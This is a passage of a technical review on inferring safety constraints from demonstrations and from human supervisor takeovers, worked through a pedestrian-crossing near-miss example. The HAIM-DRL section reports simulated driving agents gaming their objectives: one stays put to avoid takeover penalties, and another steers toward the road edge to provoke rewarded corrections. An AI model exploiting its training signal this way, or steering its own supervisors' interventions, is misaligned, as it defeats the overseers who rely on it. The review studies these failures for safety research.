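$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c)\Big)$$

where *K* is the number of tasks, π_k^E is the expert's policy for task *k*, and π_k is the learner's. The learner then retrains its policies under the new *c*. To stop the constraint from swinging back and forth, it takes into account all the policies trained so far.

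Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could walk through walls but was penalized for it. From demonstrations of one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining the ten also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together recovered roughly the right walls.

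Even demonstrations from several tasks are rarely enough to identify the constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible if there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs and some further conditions hold. A grid of 25 cells with eight moves would need 200 such policies. The researchers call exact recovery a red herring on realistic problems, because a policy can be safe without it. The constraint needs to be right only where pursuing reward would lead the policy. Investigating a near-miss has a stricter requirement, because the constraint must be right about the particular step under suspicion.

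### Staying close to what people did

Two other methods don't identify the constraint explicitly. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, which works without information about what each demonstrator wanted. It describes a policy by its average total for each of certain features, such as seconds spent close to another car. If costs are sums of these features and two policies both stay within every limit, any mixture of the two does too. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals.

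If one safe driver averages 6 seconds of tailgating per trip and no speeding, and another averages 10 seconds of speeding and no tailgating, CoCoRL permits a policy with 3 seconds of tailgating and 5 of speeding. It excludes a policy with none of either, because the demonstrations don't establish that these features are dangerous rather than required. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, and that with enough varied demonstrations by near-optimal people, the best permitted policy becomes as good as the best safe one. Kim and colleagues object that a policy confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The method is of little use for assigning blame because it limits totals over whole trips without identifying unsafe steps.

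SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, works on single steps. A network estimates the probability φ(*s*) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner values each step as

$$\varphi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\varphi(s)\big)\log \varphi(s)$$

With a task reward of 1, a state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89 and a state with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above the most similar demonstrated one.

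These values include what happens afterwards, so an action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one gets credit. At the crossing, careful drivers may never have been travelling at 20 m/s when 26 m from a pedestrian, so the whole emergency scores badly. But braking could still score higher than carrying on, because it leads to a familiar state, a stationary car.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The demonstrators steered from a keyboard and never incurred a safety cost. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each entry gives reward, then cost.

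| Task | People | Reward only | Imitation only | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Point Circle 2 | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Car Button 1 | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Car Push 2 | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

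SafeQIL's costs were 30% to 93% lower than those of an agent trained on reward alone, and lower than ICRL's on every task. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but earned much less reward on two of those three. The demonstrators' cost was zero, and only VICRL on Point Circle 2 came close, averaging 5.5. Each figure is an average of only three training runs. In one test on Point Goal 1, removing the limit on the value of unfamiliar states lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, but results varied much more between runs. The limit seems to make training more consistent, but the test doesn't show that it makes the agent safer.

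### Learning the point of no return

Careful people avoid collisions and also the states where a collision is about to become unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods that infer constraints from such behavior therefore learn the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which nothing the driver does can guarantee avoiding failure.

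Their argument has two parts. A driver who never fails never enters the tube, since entering it means failure can follow whatever the driver does. Forbidding the failure set and forbidding the tube therefore lead to the same best behaviour, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish between them. The second part concerns which of the two the learner picks. If it compares how often the expert and an unconstrained policy visit each state, the best possible classifier gives the cost

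$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each one visits the state. In the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the cost is infinite. Outside it, the cost is finite if the expert goes everywhere that is safe. Real drivers don't, so in practice the learned set may also include safe states that nobody happened to visit.

Qadri and colleagues tested the claim with Kim's algorithm and about 200 navigation tasks for a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle. One version of the car could turn and change speed more quickly than the other. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they had computed separately for the two cars, with a larger forbidden region for the less agile car. They attribute the errors in the learned constraints to parts of the space with few demonstrations. The experts were trained policies, so the experiment doesn't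 show how closely the region that careful people avoid matches the tube.

Learning the tube is better than learning the failure set for tracing a near-miss back to its cause. At the crossing, a failure means the car comes within 5 m of the pedestrian. With the pedestrian in the road and brakes that decelerate the car at 8 m/s², the tube contains every state where the gap is less than 5 + *v*²/16 metres. At 20 m/s that is 30 m, which the car reached 1.3 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out. A constraint on the failure set alone would not flag any state until the gap had shrunk to 5 m.

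The tube can include states from before the pedestrian appears, because its definition allows for the worst disturbance that might occur. Suppose pedestrians never step out when a car is less than 40 m away, and an attentive driver takes 1 second to react. To be sure of stopping 5 m short, the driver must go no faster than about 17 m/s at the 40 m mark, even if the road is empty. A learner could infer this limit from drivers who slow down for empty crossings even though it delays them.

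However, the tube goes back only as far as the last chance to avoid the danger. A driver going 20 m/s can still slow to 17 m/s in time by braking 47 m before the crossing, so if the driver accelerated 100 m before the crossing, that acceleration is outside the tube. Rules that assign blame to the last moment when the danger was avoidable have the same weakness.

The tube also depends on the vehicle. To stop 5 m short of the pedestrian from 20 m/s, a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 55 m, while the car needs 30 m. A car that learned its constraint from lorry drivers would treat gaps between 30 and 55 m as forbidden, although it could still stop. A lorry that used the car's constraint as an alarm would get the warning 25 m too late. Qadri and colleagues point out that this second kind of transfer can work if the constraint comes from a very agile system and the new system trains a policy under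 it, because the policy then has to learn its own stopping distance. Human reaction times cause a similar mismatch. An automated driver that reacts in 0.1 seconds needs 32 m and an attentive person needs 50 m, so a constraint learned from people would include 18 m that the automated driver doesn't need.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. The remaining set should be close to the failure set. It is easier to transfer but leaves out the states that led up to the failure.

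### A near-miss among the safe runs

All these methods treat the demonstrations as evidence of what is allowed, so if a near-miss is included, they count the dangerous states it visited as allowed. In Chou and colleagues' integer program, every cell on a safe run is safe by definition, no matter how many other drivers avoided it. If the crossing run is in the set, being 1 m from a pedestrian counts as safe, and so does being 26 m away at 20 m/s. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. One near-miss in a thousand runs can therefore prevent a method from learning a constraint that the other 999 support.

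Rare dangerous steps cause less error under ICRL's objective, because a rare step raises φ less than a common one. But if φ is flexible enough, the best-fitting policy still takes a rewarding but dangerous step about as often as the demonstrators did. If one driver in a thousand races towards the crossing, the fitted policy does so about one time in a thousand.

A near-miss can sometimes be detected because it contradicts the other evidence. Suppose a more efficient route crosses A, B and C, careful drivers have visited A and C, and the near-miss went through B. All three cells are marked safe, although at least one has to be unsafe, so the integer program has no solution. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) handles such contradictions by having the program ignore as few of the more efficient routes as possible. This makes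 sense when those routes are doubtful, but here it discards the evidence against B and keeps the near-miss.

If somebody has already identified the near-miss, the program could treat it like a lower-cost run and require at least one unsafe cell on it. Elimination can then find a cause only if that cause never occurs in a safe run, so the result depends on what the cells record. In the 100 invented drives past the crossing, both the acceleration and hard braking also occurred in safe drives. If each cell records only the action, the safe drives clear both, which may leave nothing to blame. If the cells also record speed and the gap to the pedestrian, the safe drives still clear the acceleration on the empty road, and blame goes to the emergency itself, including the braking.

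### Detours with no reason behind them

A clumsy demonstrator causes the opposite error. If someone takes a longer route because they missed a turning, prefer a quiet street or don't know about a shortcut, the learner infers that the shorter route is dangerous.

The simplest protection is a tolerance. If a demonstration might be up to 10% worse than the best safe route, Chou and colleagues count another route as evidence only if the demonstration is more than 10% worse than that route. For a 12-minute trip, only routes shorter than 10.9 minutes then count. With a tolerance of 25%, the limit is 9.6 minutes, so the 10-minute direct road is no longer suspect. But a tolerance large enough to allow for clumsy drivers can also cause the method to miss real constraints.

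In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees, Chou and colleagues assigned each run they compared with a demonstration a probability of being unsafe. The probability was one if the run's cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's, and fell steadily to zero as the two costs became equal. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of these labels would be wrong. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, their method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward.

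Another protection is to report how certain each conclusion is. The 2019 method of Chou and colleagues can test any state by assuming first that it is safe and then that it is unsafe. The answer is definite if only one assumption fits the data and "unsure" if both do. The method can also sample many constraints that fit the data and count how often they make each state unsafe. These answers are only as reliable as the method's other assumptions, including its tolerance for clumsiness and the shape of the unsafe region.

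Papadopoulos and Vouros describe variants of ICRL in which the user chooses a confidence level, and the method looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Extra strictness is sensible when the goal is a safe policy, but it is less suitable for assigning blame because a stricter constraint also prohibits more actions that are harmless.

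## Human takeovers as a late signal of danger

A takeover by a human supervisor is more direct evidence of danger than a detour. The log shows that someone judged the system's behavior in a specific situation unacceptable, and what that person did instead. But the recorded time is when the person acted, and the fault came earlier.

### Noticing, judging and acting

Before taking over, a supervisor has to notice a problem, judge that the system won't fix it, and reach for the controls. Judging can take the longest, because systems often recover by themselves, and a supervisor who stepped in at every small deviation would do most of the driving.

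Suppose an automated system drives the run at the pedestrian crossing while a supervisor watches. It speeds up on an empty road, holds 20 m/s, and doesn't react when the pedestrian steps out. The supervisor brakes 1.5 seconds later and the car stops 1 m short.

| Time relative to the takeover | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 to 5 s before | The system accelerates from 14 to 20 m/s |
| 5 to 1.5 s before | It holds 20 m/s on an empty road |
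| 1.5 to 0 s before | The pedestrian is in the road and the system carries on |
| 0 to 2.5 s after | The supervisor brakes |

The system made two mistakes here, accelerating and failing to brake, both before the takeover. The first action recorded after the takeover is the rescue.

### TAMER: spreading feedback over reaction times

Knox and Stone dealt with a simpler form of this lag in 2009, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In their method, TAMER, a person watches an agent and presses a button to approve or disapprove. TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action, and the agent picks the action with the best predicted feedback.

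Each press comes a little after the action that prompted it, so TAMER divides the feedback among recent steps using a distribution *f* of human reaction times. If step *k* began at time *b*ₖ and ended at *e*ₖ, and the feedback arrived at time *t*, the step's share is

$$c_k = \int_{t-e_k}^{t-b_k} f(x)\,dx$$

The weight *c*ₖ is the probability that the delay was the right length for step *k* to have prompted the press. The learner then adjusts its predictions *H* to bring the weighted sum Σ *c*ₖ *H*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ) closer to the feedback.

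Suppose each step lasts a quarter of a second and reaction times are equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

| Step took place | Share of the feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 s before the press | 8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 s before | 42% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 s before | 42% |
| 0.75 to 1 s before | 8% |
| earlier | 0% |

When a person presses the button to signal disapproval, the learner assigns blame to some harmless steps. Over many presses, an action that keeps prompting disapproval is blamed every time, while the steps around it vary, so that action accumulates more blame than they do.

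With this distribution, feedback from a takeover at the crossing would go only to actions in the last 0.8 seconds. The acceleration ended 5 seconds before the takeover, so it would get none. A wider distribution would reach it, but if *f* were spread evenly over 30 seconds, each quarter-second step would get less than 1% of the feedback. TAMER corrects for people's reaction time but has no way to correct for the time a mistake takes to become visible.

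### ValueFormer: moving the start of the bad interval

Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, use takeovers to train a failure detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. The detector is a small network that reads the last 8 seconds of camera images and joint positions and estimates the probability that something is going wrong. It can learn from intervals that people mark by hand, but a fleet of robots would produce more failures than anyone could review. The station where people supervise the robot already logs every takeover, so Sa and colleagues turn the log into labels:

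- They label everything from 1.5 seconds before a takeover to 3 seconds after it starts as bad.
- They leave the run-up, from 5 to 1.5 seconds before, out of the loss for the failure signal, because nobody knows whether the mistake had begun.
- They label the rest of the run as good.

Leaving out the run-up makes sense when its labels are in doubt, since a wrong label would do more harm than a missing one. Training on these labels as well as the hand-made ones greatly improved detection on 24 runs kept out of training, with the alarm set to go off falsely on 5% of frames.

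| | Hand-made labels only | With takeover labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the takeover | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

Sa and colleagues point out that the labels for the test runs also came from takeovers, so the precision measures how well the detector predicts when this supervisor will step in. They measured the warning time from the raw log, so it doesn't depend on the 1.5-second shift.

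They also report that the detector's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, roughly half of its 8-second window. If an alarm comes about 4 seconds after the failure and 2.4 seconds before the takeover, the takeover comes more than 6 seconds after the failure. This estimate is rough because it adds two separate figures, but it suggests that the 1.5-second shift is too short even for this robot.

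The detector's output can also determine which data the robot learns from. In one version, the robot's policy is retrained without the frames that the detector marks as failing, and each takeover frame gets a weight of at least 9. This policy completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 for a policy that used the takeover log alone, but a difference that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45). It also never picked up ingredients it had already placed, which the comparison policy did four times. The original policy, before any training on takeovers, never did this either.

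### A fault thirty seconds back

Labelling the crossing run by the same rules would place the start of the bad interval at exactly the right moment, because the supervisor happened to take 1.5 seconds.

| Stretch of the run | Label | Weight in retraining, if the detector reproduces its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | good | 1 |
| Holding 20 m/s on an empty road | none | uncertain |
| Carrying on towards the pedestrian | bad | 0 |
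| Supervisor's braking | bad | at least 9 |

The retrained system would learn to brake for pedestrians, not to avoid braking, because the weights mark the supervisor's actions as worth copying whatever the label. But it would also copy the acceleration at full weight, because a fixed shift counts everything before the run-up as good behaviour.

The detector's 8-second window adds a second problem when the fault occurred 30 seconds before the supervisor reacted. The frames that show the fault are no longer in the window, so even with perfect labels the detector couldn't link the fault to the reaction unless the fault left some trace that was still visible.

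A longer shift would mislabel more harmless steps. In a recording with ten steps per second, moving the start of the bad interval back 30 seconds would mark 300 steps as bad, most of them harmless. Excluding those 30 seconds instead would keep the system from learning that the fault was good, but it would teach the system nothing about the fault and discard a lot of data. The sandwich robot's supervised runs contain 362,000 frames and 333 takeovers. If the station recorded 30 frames per second, the rate of the robot's control loop, a takeover occurred about every 36 seconds. Excluding the 30 seconds before each takeover could discard more than half of the recordings.

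No single shift is right if some faults take two seconds to show and others take thirty. For failed runs, Sa and colleagues instead ask an annotator to mark the stage of the task (patty, cheese, lettuce and so on) at which the run went wrong. The target value rises as in a successful run until that stage, then falls. This avoids marking down a good start, which a label on the whole run would do.

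They tried using a language model that can read images to find the failed stage. Its estimates were off by an average of 21% of the run, or about 15 seconds in a typical 73-second run. They had judged an error of 10% to be usable, so a person still traces the failure back to its stage.

### What the steps before a takeover mean

Sirius, introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany et al., 2023), uses a simpler rule. When training the robot to imitate the behavior in its logs, it gives little or no weight to the steps just before a takeover and extra weight to the takeover itself. This needs no detector, but like any fixed window, it treats a mistake made before the window as ordinary data.

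Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) studied an even sparser signal, stop-feedback, where the supervisor can only halt the run. The learner has to infer which states are dangerous from where the stops occurred. It has no correction to copy, so it at least cannot learn a clumsy rescue as good behaviour.

Instead of choosing a window, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. Their model assumes that a supervisor compares two things, the value of what they would do themselves and the value of what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover in state *s*, if the person would take action *a*, is

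$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\,Q(s,a') - c\Big)$$

Here *Q* is the value of an action, π̂ is how the supervisor expects the robot to behave, *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose braking for a pedestrian is worth 4 more than carrying on, and *c* is 2. The supervisor takes over with probability Φ(2), or 98%, if they expect the car to carry on, and Φ(−2), or 2%, if they expect it to brake.

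Whether a danger leads to a takeover can depend on how much the supervisor trusts the system. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model also lets the robot learn from steps without a takeover, which they take as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough.

At the crossing, that reading is wrong for the 1.5 seconds in which the car ignored the pedestrian. The supervisor was still reacting, but the model doesn't account for reaction time, so it treats those steps as approved, as well as the acceleration. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, and that people may wait to see whether a failure is recoverable before taking control.

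MILE had or tied for the best success rate on all four simulated tasks in the main comparison. However, the simulated supervisor used MILE's own model to decide when to step in, which must have helped. A test with a real robot arm is better evidence. The robot had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. With MILE, it reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised runs, while the other methods barely improved. In a study with ten participants, MILE's model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

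### When people really step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked such assumptions against about 200,000 steps of data from eight people, who each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. To judge each moment, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and an estimate of how valuable each state and action was.

The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to bad actions. The difference was that progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested three rules for predicting takeovers on held-out data.

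| Rule | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Progress has stalled over nine steps | 18% | 61% |

Stalled progress is the best predictor of the three, though more than four in five of its predictions are false alarms. The set-up partly explains this finding, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Only a simulated object was at stake. People supervising a car would presumably react to sudden hazards as well as to a lack of progress.

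When a person takes over because nothing has improved for a while, no step just before the takeover stands out as the mistake. The robot may have gone wrong earlier, when it entered a situation it couldn't leave.

The corrections were also less reliable than many methods assume. According to the reference values, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where tossing a coin would give 50%. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they started. A learner that always treats the human action as good and the robot's as bad would therefore be wrong in roughly a third to a half of cases. (Some of these corrections may have been the start of a different but workable strategy that the reference policy didn't value.)

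### Why a penalty for takeovers can stop the car

In *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a simulated car that received a fixed penalty for every takeover learned to stay where it started. It reached its destination in 2% of test runs, compared with 85% for the full method.

HAIM-DRL learns without any reward for progress. Its objective values the supervisor's actions above the car's own in states where the supervisor takes over, encourages variety, and subtracts penalties for takeovers and for disturbing the traffic behind. A fixed takeover penalty favors standing still, which never triggers a takeover, over driving, which sometimes does. Little else in the objective offsets this.

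Huang and colleagues tentatively blame the timing of the takeovers. The penalty applies to the action the car was about to take at the first step of the takeover. If the supervisor is a second late, that action may be sensible, but it is still penalised. After enough late takeovers, nearly every kind of driving has been penalised.

Their remedy, which they took from an earlier method, makes the cost depend on how far the two actions disagree:

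$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{car}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{car}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. If the car is accelerating straight ahead, (0, 0.5), and the supervisor brakes, (0, −1), the cost is 2. If the car has already started to brake when the supervisor takes over, the cost is 0, so a late takeover no longer penalizes the car for braking.

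The formula compares only directions, so a car that brakes gently while the supervisor brakes as hard as possible also receives no penalty. At the crossing, braking too gently could mean hitting the pedestrian instead of stopping in time. The acceleration receives no direct penalty either. HAIM-DRL's critic can pass the penalty for a takeover back to earlier actions, with the usual difficulties of discounting and delay.

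With no takeover cost, the car also succeeded in only 2% of test runs. It drove towards the edge of the road, apparently because the supervisor's corrections there had a high value and were easy to provoke. Both results come from a single training run with one supervisor, so the exact figures mean little, though the two ways of failing are easy to understand.

Q-OIL has to guard against the same temptation because it pays a bonus for takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a small reward *b* to each step that a person controls, to encourage the robot to explore in the directions people suggest. With a single critic and a discount factor of 0.99, an action 20 steps before the takeover would receive 82% of that bonus, as a reward for getting into trouble. They use two critics instead. One learns only from the task reward, and the other, which guides the policy, learns towards

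$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

The critic trained without the bonus estimates the value of everything after the current step, so the bonus can't pass back to earlier actions. In simulation, success with one critic fell as the bonus grew, but success with two stayed steady over a fifty-fold range of bonuses. Separating the critics keeps earlier actions from getting undeserved credit, but any blame for those actions has to come from the task reward.

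### Learning from the direction of a correction

A correction can also be evidence about the constraint itself. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a correction's direction, such as "left" or "brake", but not its size. They model the constraint as a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and each correction rules out some possible weights. Their robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, avoiding plans that violate its current estimate of the constraint.

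They make two assumptions about someone who corrects the robot. The current plan is still safe in that person's eyes, because it is useless to correct a car after it has crashed. And the correction is, on average, an improvement once both the task and the safety margin count, with the margin counting for more as it gets thinner. If *J* is the cost of the plan for the task and *m* − *D* is the margin, an improvement is anything that lowers

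$$J - \kappa \ln(m - D)$$

where κ sets the importance of safety. At the crossing, *m* could be the distance that the plan leaves to the pedestrian, and *D* the unknown distance that the supervisor insists on. Suppose each extra metre adds 1 to *J*, and κ is 4.

1. The plan leaves 12 m and the supervisor signals "brake". The plan is still safe, so *D* is less than 12. Giving up progress for distance is an improvement only if the margin is 4 m or less, so *D* is at least 8.
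2. Another plan leaves 14 m and the supervisor signals "faster". That is an improvement only if the margin is 4 m or more, so *D* is at most 10.

Two one-word corrections have narrowed *D* to between 8 and 10 m. With *r* unknown weights instead of one distance, each correction removes part of an *r*-dimensional region of possible weights. The robot always tries the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Xie and colleagues prove that every correction then removes at least 1/*r* of that region, which limits the number of corrections needed. For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, they calculate a limit of about 17, and the method needed 11.8 on average. A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.

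The corrections in that test came from a program that knew the true constraint. With people, lag would be a problem because every cut is permanent. Suppose the supervisor at the crossing insists on 11 m and signals "brake" when the plan leaves 12 m, but the plan leaves only 10 m by the time the signal registers. The method concludes that *D* is below 10 m and discards the correct answer. It can sometimes detect that no possible weights fit, because its estimate drifts to the edge of its starting region, but an error caused by lag may not produce that drift.

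Xie and colleagues also compared their directional method with one based on stop-feedback, which assumes that people step in close to the boundary of what is safe. The stop-feedback method's estimates were inaccurate when the simulated person sometimes reacted well before the boundary, while the directional method was accurate at every distance tested. So early corrections don't make the directional method less accurate, but late ones violate its assumptions.

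In principle, the method could also learn to avoid the acceleration if speed on the approach to a crossing were one of the features. But a supervisor would have to signal "slower" while the road was still empty, before any sign of danger.

### How people judge a run that ended well

All these methods depend on somebody recognising danger, and people are less likely to recognise it when nothing bad happens. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to evaluate the manager of a space mission in stories that differed only in their outcome. People rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission succeeded without a near-miss, and well above one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm. Those who knew that the rover had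 come through earlier storms unharmed were much more willing to take the risk, although everyone saw the same odds of damage.

In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more complacent after a near-miss that seemed like a disaster avoided, but more cautious after one that seemed like a disaster that almost happened. The wider tendency to judge a decision by its result is well established. Baron and Hershey described it in 1988, and Aiyer and colleagues replicated one of their experiments in 2023.

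A reviewer who watches a car stop 1 m from a pedestrian faces a similar judgement to these people, though none of them were labelling recordings for a machine. If reviewers mark some near-misses as safe, those errors all make the driving look safer than it was. Suppose they mark five of the ten near-misses as safe in the 100 invented drives past the crossing. RLSF's score for accelerating then rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If the car was 1 m from a pedestrian in every near-miss and in no other drive, the score for being that close rises from 0 to 0.5, which is just enough for RLSF to mark it as safe.

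One precaution is to stop each clip before the outcome and ask how much room was left, rather than whether the run was safe. Hiding the outcome may not be enough, because TRIAGE's judge never saw the outcome and still did worse on successful runs when it didn't reason first.

Supervisors may be affected as well as reviewers. A supervisor who has seen several close calls end without harm may wait longer before the next takeover. The lag would then grow over time, so a 1.5-second shift that was right in the first week would be too short by the tenth.
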